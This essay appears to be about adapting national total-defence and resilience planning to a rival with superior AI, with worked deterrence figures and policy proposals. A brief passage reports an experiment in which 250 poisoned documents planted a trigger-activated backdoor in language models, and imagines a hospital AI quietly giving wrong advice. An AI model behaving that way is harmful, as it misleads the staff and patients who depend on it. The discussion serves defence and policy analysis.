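Total defence prepares a country for an enemy that can make only a few serious attacks, because each one uses up soldiers, missiles or trained saboteurs. A rival with better AI might attack thousands of times using very few resources, or gain power without attacking. Many of these preparations would still limit the harm. But they would deter the rival only if the six conditions for deterrence by resilience still held, and AI makes most of those conditions harder to meet.

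### The six conditions against a rival with better AI

#### Recovery can erase the gain

AI may make irreparable losses more common, though it does not change which losses a country can repair. Ward's *Our enemies are working out how to bring Britain to a standstill* reports that Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, called biological weapons the most worrying misuse of AI but said the danger had not yet been realised. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) doubt that investment in defensive technology can solve the problem, because such weapons seem much easier to develop than to defend against. A hostile government still has reasons to avoid them, since an epidemic could reach its own population.

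Some losses that look permanent are partly recoverable. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a company could keep misleading documents on its servers to make stolen files less useful. It also notes that Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have rerun elections.

Recovery can't begin until someone notices the damage. Mukkamala's *The AI Race Will Be Won By Countries That Can Recover* cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, in language models of very different sizes. That backdoor was narrow, but if an attacker made a hospital's AI system give slightly wrong advice, the staff might not realise for months that they should switch to their fallback.

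#### Recovery is faster than exploitation

AI can speed up an attack on software far more than it can speed up the delivery of a transformer. It could also let an attacker strike many places at once. Suppose a country has three repair crews, each of which can restore one substation a day. If three substations fail, power is back everywhere after a day, but if thirty fail, some districts wait ten days. The larger attack raises r even though the crews work as fast as before.

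The United States usually copes with disasters by sending help from unaffected regions. Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026) warns that an AI-enabled attack could cause crises in many regions at once and leave little help to send. A House of Lords committee similarly found that Britain's national and local plans could not cope with simultaneous shocks, such as an AI-driven cyberattack combined with a water failure and a biological hazard, according to London Loves Business' *‘Britain is dangerously exposed’*.

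Services also depend on each other. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York in 2012. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because staff could not get to work by road or rail.

#### The attacker believes this

A rival with better AI may also have better intelligence about its target. This would help a country that can recover quickly and hurt one that relies on a reputation for doing so.

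The greater difficulty is that defenders have little evidence of their resilience to show a rival. Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts to build resilience to AI risks as "uneven and largely untested". A government that doesn't know how long its hospitals would take to recover from an AI-enabled attack will struggle to convince anyone else that they would recover quickly. The rival may also believe, perhaps correctly, that its newest system can do things no exercise has covered.

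#### Each attempt costs enough to matter

In the worked example, an attack costs 15, the expected punishment is 5, and the attacker has a 0.8 chance of initial success against an objective worth 100. The threshold r* is 0.25, so a country with an r of 0.2 deters the attack. If AI cuts the attacker's cost from 15 to 2, the threshold becomes

r* = (2 + 5) / (0.8 × 100) = 0.0875

An attacker that used to expect to lose 4 by attacking now expects to gain 9, even though the country recovers just as well as before.

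Low costs also make unlikely attacks worth repeating. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. An attacker needs 20 attempts on average to succeed. At 15 each they cost 300, three times what the objective is worth, but at 2 each they cost only 40. Punishment can still make a difference. If each attempt also brought an expected punishment of 5, the 20 attempts would cost 140, more than the attacker would gain even if it kept the whole prize.

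If defenders closed enough flaws to reduce each attempt's chance of success to 1 per cent, an attacker who tried 50 times would have a just under 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before the attacker does, which lowers p, and to help rebuild systems after a break-in, which lowers r. AI may also help identify the attacker, which raises E. The table starts from the worked example and shows how large each change would have to be.

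| Situation | Threshold r* | Actual r | Attacker's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.25 | 0.2 | −4 |
| AI cuts the attacker's cost to 2 | 0.0875 | 0.2 | +9 |
| Defender then halves p to 0.4 | 0.175 | 0.2 | +1 |
| Defender halves r instead | 0.0875 | 0.1 | +1 |
| Defender halves both | 0.175 | 0.1 | −3 |
| Defender raises expected punishment to 15 instead | 0.2125 | 0.2 | −1 |

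Halving either p or r nearly removes the attacker's net gain, but only halving both restores deterrence. These numbers are illustrative, and a rival with better AI might raise p again.

There is some evidence that defensive AI works. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for unknown software flaws, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. DARPA, the American defence research agency, is funding a project to translate old code into a language that rules out a common type of flaw. Bengio and colleagues warn that tools for finding flaws can also help attackers, so nobody knows which side will benefit more.

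The organisations that most need defensive AI are often the least able to use it. The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots* reports that an American executive order of June 2026 is meant to get defensive AI to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A country without leading AI companies could still keep up in defence by asking an ally for similar help.

#### No softer target or other route gives the same gain

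In the earlier example, a resilient country diverted the attacker to its neighbour. That works when the attacker has the resources for only one attack. If each attempt takes few resources, the attacker can attack both countries, and the resilient one benefits less from being the harder target.

When each attempt takes little effort, an attacker can also try every supplier of a well-protected company. Jackson recalls that in the years after the September 2001 terrorist attacks, people worried that companies might not invest in protection because harm could still reach them through a less careful partner. He expects the same weakest-link problem with AI.

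Some suppliers serve so many customers that an attacker could get into almost everything through them. Mukkamala cites figures showing that the three largest cloud providers received about 67 per cent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for about 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. Mukkamala runs a security company and has a stake in the subject, but such concentration does make truly separate backups harder to arrange.

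#### The damage is survivable

Most countries could probably survive the cyberattacks seen so far. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airlines, businesses and public services around the world. The Cipher Brief's *Deterrence Is Not Enough in the Age of Synthetic Asymmetry* puts the losses at about $10 billion, but the disruption did not threaten any country's existence.

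An engineered epidemic might overwhelm a country's total defence. So might a long series of smaller shocks, if it wore out repair crews and used up stocks faster than the country could replace them. Russia's later strikes on Ukraine's power stations, for example, damaged them faster than crews could repair them.

### Parts of total defence that are likely to carry over

The parts of total defence that carry over best start from what a society needs. A hospital needs water whether a missile or an AI agent stopped the pumps. Finland's list of vital functions, or the shorter Estonian list called the Minimum Viable State, would therefore need few changes, mainly the addition of AI itself. The American medicines regulator has authorised more than 1,600 medical devices that use AI, according to Mukkamala, and about 81 per cent of North American utilities already use AI-related technology. Jackson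 would count the data centres that run such systems as critical infrastructure. He wants their operators to be able to shut off one customer's misbehaving AI without cutting off the other customers in the building.

Rehearsed fallbacks carry over for the same reason. In 2021 hackers attacked the Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the American east coast, and disrupted its billing and deliveries. Small Wars Journal suggests that a key mistake may have been failing to plan properly for stopping and restarting the pipeline by hand. It recommends preparing three backups for every essential system, each simpler than the last, as the American military does. The House of Lords committee wants Britain to keep its broadcast television network partly because it might still work when other communications fail.

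However, AI could make fallbacks harder to maintain. Jackson warns that a company may redesign its operations so thoroughly around AI that it can no longer run them manually. Keeping that ability means paying for equipment and training that look wasteful in every year without an attack. Companies will be tempted to stop paying, which is why legal duties also carry over.

Bengio and colleagues explain that the benefits of resilience spread across society, so each company tends to invest too little in it. Switzerland addressed this by requiring builders to provide shelters and importers to hold stocks. The AI equivalent might require companies to limit what their agents can do. A cap on orders per hour, one of Jackson's examples, would stop an agent that tried to order thousands of parts when its owner needed one. Governments can also use rewards, such as tax credits or preference in public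 contracts. Several AI companies have signed a code of practice that commits them to reporting serious incidents to the EU, though Bengio and colleagues considered it too early to judge the effect.

Reserves of skilled people remain valuable because much recovery work is physical. Sweden's register of electricians would be as useful after an AI-enabled blackout as after a bombing. Such a register might also need to include retired operators who remember how to run a water plant without AI.

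Common minimum standards become more important, since an attacker who can make attempts with little effort can test every member of an alliance. These standards will be difficult to meet. IISS's *Civil defence in Europe* (2026) describes the Nordic model as a strong blueprint, but finds that difficulties in carrying out reforms have held back readiness even in Sweden and Finland.

### Parts that are harder to carry over

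A country can store diesel because it knows its generators will need it, but it cannot store a vaccine against a pathogen that nobody has made yet, or a patch for a flaw that nobody has found. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says the main challenge for this kind of work is preparing for unknown incidents. The nearest substitute is to keep the means of responding ready. The Cipher Brief recommends vaccine factories kept permanently ready to produce, along with antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. Ordinary stocks still matter, because new kinds of attack can cause familiar shortages. Britain imports 80 per cent of the active ingredient for penicillin, so the Lords committee's call to replace "just-in-time" deliveries with "just-in-case" stocks makes sense whoever interrupts the supply.

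Planning cycles are a more serious mismatch. Sweden plans its defence in periods of about five years, and NATO assesses resilience goals every four. On 22 June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models capable of serious hacking were "months away" from being widely available. The Cipher Brief notes that such models could make a three-year defence plan outdated before its first review. Outside experts replied that these models were not an entirely new kind of threat, and the agencies mostly recommended familiar measures such as faster patching. This suggests that governments can keep planning shelters, grain stores and power lines over many years, but need to review software, access rights and emergency procedures every few months.

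Terrain and distance protected the older total defence systems, but they don't stop attacks through software. The Alps, for example, would not slow an intruder in a Swiss bank's network. Distance still matters when a rival wants to move troops, and it could be a disadvantage for a country whose data or spare parts are on another continent.

Self-reliance may be the hardest part to carry over. Cold War planners worried about relying on foreign oil, but a country can stockpile oil. An AI service run from a foreign data centre can be cut off the same day. Mukkamala mentions a model provider that sharply reduced a coding start-up's direct access with less than five days' notice. The Cipher Brief reports that the United States has already restricted exports of a leading AI model on national security grounds. If the supplier is in the rival's territory, the rival could threaten to cut off the service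 instead of attacking.

A government could keep a copy of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, and run it on its own computers, where no supplier could withdraw it. The copy would be a kind of strategic reserve, but it would go out of date much faster than stored grain and would need chips and electricity to run. The best open-weight models are currently Chinese, so a country worried about China would also have to check them for backdoors. Fallbacks that use no AI avoid these problems but provide slower service.

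### Gains that need no attack

Total defence is limited as a model mainly because it offers no way to counter a rival that uses AI to become richer and stronger without attacking anyone.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains how a lead could keep growing without any aggression. If AI and robots can replace human workers, a country can invest its output in creating more labour, which produces more output to invest. Growth might then speed up over time instead of staying at a few per cent a year. Forethought illustrates this with the formula

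Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. Under this formula the growth rate is k times current output, so larger economies grow faster. Suppose k is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, growing by 2 and 1 per cent a year. After 25 years the larger economy is three times the size of the smaller one, after 40 years it is six times the size, and after 49 years about 51 times. In year 50 the formula gives the larger country infinite output, so it can describe only a limited period.

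Forethought calls the argument speculative and acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth so much. One objection it considers is that countries that trade with one another grow together, so a leader with a quarter of the world economy would fall behind if the other three quarters formed one trading bloc. Another is that followers can copy what the leader has invented. American AI companies would also probably want to sell their services to German factories, for example, which would put the new robots in Germany. Forethought concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the world only by working hard to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely version is a bloc of the United States and its allies that extends today's export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

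*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two competing economies and reaches a compatible result. The model tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, breadth of AI use and amount of hardware. Wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions. In some, the follower caught up because technology spread or investment was slow to adjust. In others, a modest early lead grew into extreme dominance, even when AI did not improve itself.

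In the simulations, a follower that acted while the gap was small achieved much more than one that waited. A follower could delay or avoid dominance that came from reinvested profits, but could do little once self-improving AI was driving the gap. The model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that countries can deploy it reliably, without accidents or misuse. The simulations show what could happen under those assumptions, but don't estimate how likely it is.

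A rival's peaceful growth can strengthen deterrence because it raises S, the attacker's payoff from not attacking. In the reworked example, where an attack costs only 2, the threshold is 0.2125 for a rival that would gain 10 from staying at peace, so it again has no reason to attack a country with an r of 0.2. This holds only if the rival would lose that gain by attacking, perhaps because other countries would impose sanctions. The effect may also be temporary, because a rival that keeps growing might eventually be able to afford forces that no amount of preparation could resist.

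Total defence protects a country's independence, but not its relative power. Finland and Switzerland never expected to match their larger neighbours, and could call their policy a success if those neighbours left them alone. For a small state, the same aim may be enough in a world with advanced AI. It would not be enough for a great power that wants to preserve a balance with its main competitor. Preserving that balance takes access to chips and models, widespread use of AI, and trade with other countries in the same position, which resilience measures such as stockpiling spare transformers do not provide.

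Jackson thinks governments overlook the connection between the two aims. He finds that neither the US AI Action Plan nor China's current five-year plan treats managing AI risk well as a source of national advantage. His argument that resilience lets a country keep more of its own growth is sound. But under Sytsma's less favourable assumptions, the leader's gains would quickly exceed anything a follower could save by having fewer accidents.

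### Attempts to build the missing parts

Researchers began to adapt these ideas to AI before the hacking advances of 2026. In 2024 Bernardi and colleagues argued that governments could not rely only on controlling which AI systems companies build and who can use them. Training a language model as capable as OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later one company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As more organisations could afford such models, controls would become harder to enforce. Society would also have to reduce the harm that a given level of AI could do, which they called "adaptation".

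Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoiding harmful use, defending against it and remedying its effects, and they connect avoidance to deterrence by denial and by punishment. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick an arms company's staff into revealing passwords. The company could make its staff's contact details harder to find, which raises the criminal's cost, C, and the state could threaten prosecution, which raises E. Training staff to recognise such emails lowers p. Limiting what a buyer can do with stolen plans lowers r.

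They use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep adapting by repeatedly identifying new risks, choosing responses, and checking whether they worked. This is broader than recovery from a single shock, and it suits a threat that changes faster than a defence plan. They also recommended releasing powerful models in stages so that defenders could prepare. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview gave defenders a short head start, but Small Wars Journal reports that companies were soon using Chinese open-weight models with comparable abilities.

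#### Measuring a society's capacity

A government that wants to improve its resilience, or to prove it to a rival, needs some way to measure it. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose indicators in three groups:

| Group | What it covers | Possible indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Conditions that make harm more likely | Reliance on digital services; population health |
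| Coping capacity | Ability to respond and recover straight after a shock | Supply of security specialists; medical stockpiles |
| Adaptive capacity | Policies that reduce risk over the longer term | Training of future specialists; checks on orders of synthetic DNA |

They tried the framework on Australia, using public data on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological attacks. They found several gaps, including in medical stockpiles and the cyber workforce. But much of the data was old, and they found no cybersecurity index with usable detail. They also had no standard for how much resilience is enough, so they could not tell whether Australia's results were good or bad and did not give it a score.

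NATO's baseline requirements have the same problem. Indicators of this kind also mostly count resources, but a country with many security specialists can still take three weeks to restore its payment system. The framework is still useful for finding weaknesses, and AI companies could use it to decide where a new model needs stronger safeguards. A follow-up, *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026), extends it to companies and to AI agents.

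Bengio and colleagues found the same shortage of evidence across the field. Some measures, such as procedures for responding to cyberattacks, are fairly mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage. Hardly anyone has tested whether either kind works against AI-enabled threats. Funding is growing from a low base. The British AI Security Institute has offered up to £4 million in grants for protecting society's systems, and Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million fund. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of several causes it covers. By comparison, private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024.

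#### Proposals for AI civil defence

Several writers in 2026 proposed something closer to total defence. A Small Wars Journal article, citing Sweden and Taiwan as models, proposes that the United States train volunteers in first aid and rescue, stock food and medicine locally, and encourage households to buy batteries and generators. Hospitals would practise treating mass casualties during computer failures. Each community would prepare to manage on its own for a time, because help from other regions might not come.

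Jackson starts with individuals, advising those who let an AI agent manage their money to keep a separate account that the agent cannot reach. He also suggests a public service for reporting misbehaving AI, based on the American "See Something, Say Something" campaign against terrorism, though he acknowledges that the reports in that campaign were of limited accuracy. After an incident, operators of power and water networks would need to find out quickly what had gone wrong so that they could fix it and regain the public's trust.

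The Cipher Brief makes the strongest claim for deterrence, that resilience ensures an attacker "gains nothing even if an attack succeeds". That would require an r of zero, which no country has achieved. It also defends the expense by listing the costs of past failures, such as the CrowdStrike outage, but those figures don't show how much of the loss better preparation would have prevented, or what that preparation would have cost. The other proposals don't include cost estimates either. Most of their measures would limit harm whether or not they deterred a rival.

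Britain has started to act on some of these ideas. Its updated National Risk Register adds cyberattacks on water supplies, police communications and national data systems, and cites the growing sophistication of AI, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Warns AI Could Target Water Supplies and Police Systems*. Officials are also revising the government's secret emergency plans, known as the War Books, for the first time since 2004. In 2027 ministers and hundreds of officials will take part in the country's largest home defence exercise in decades, with simulated cyberattacks. If the organisers also had hospitals and water companies switch to their fallbacks and published how long it took, the public and any rival could use the results to judge British resilience.
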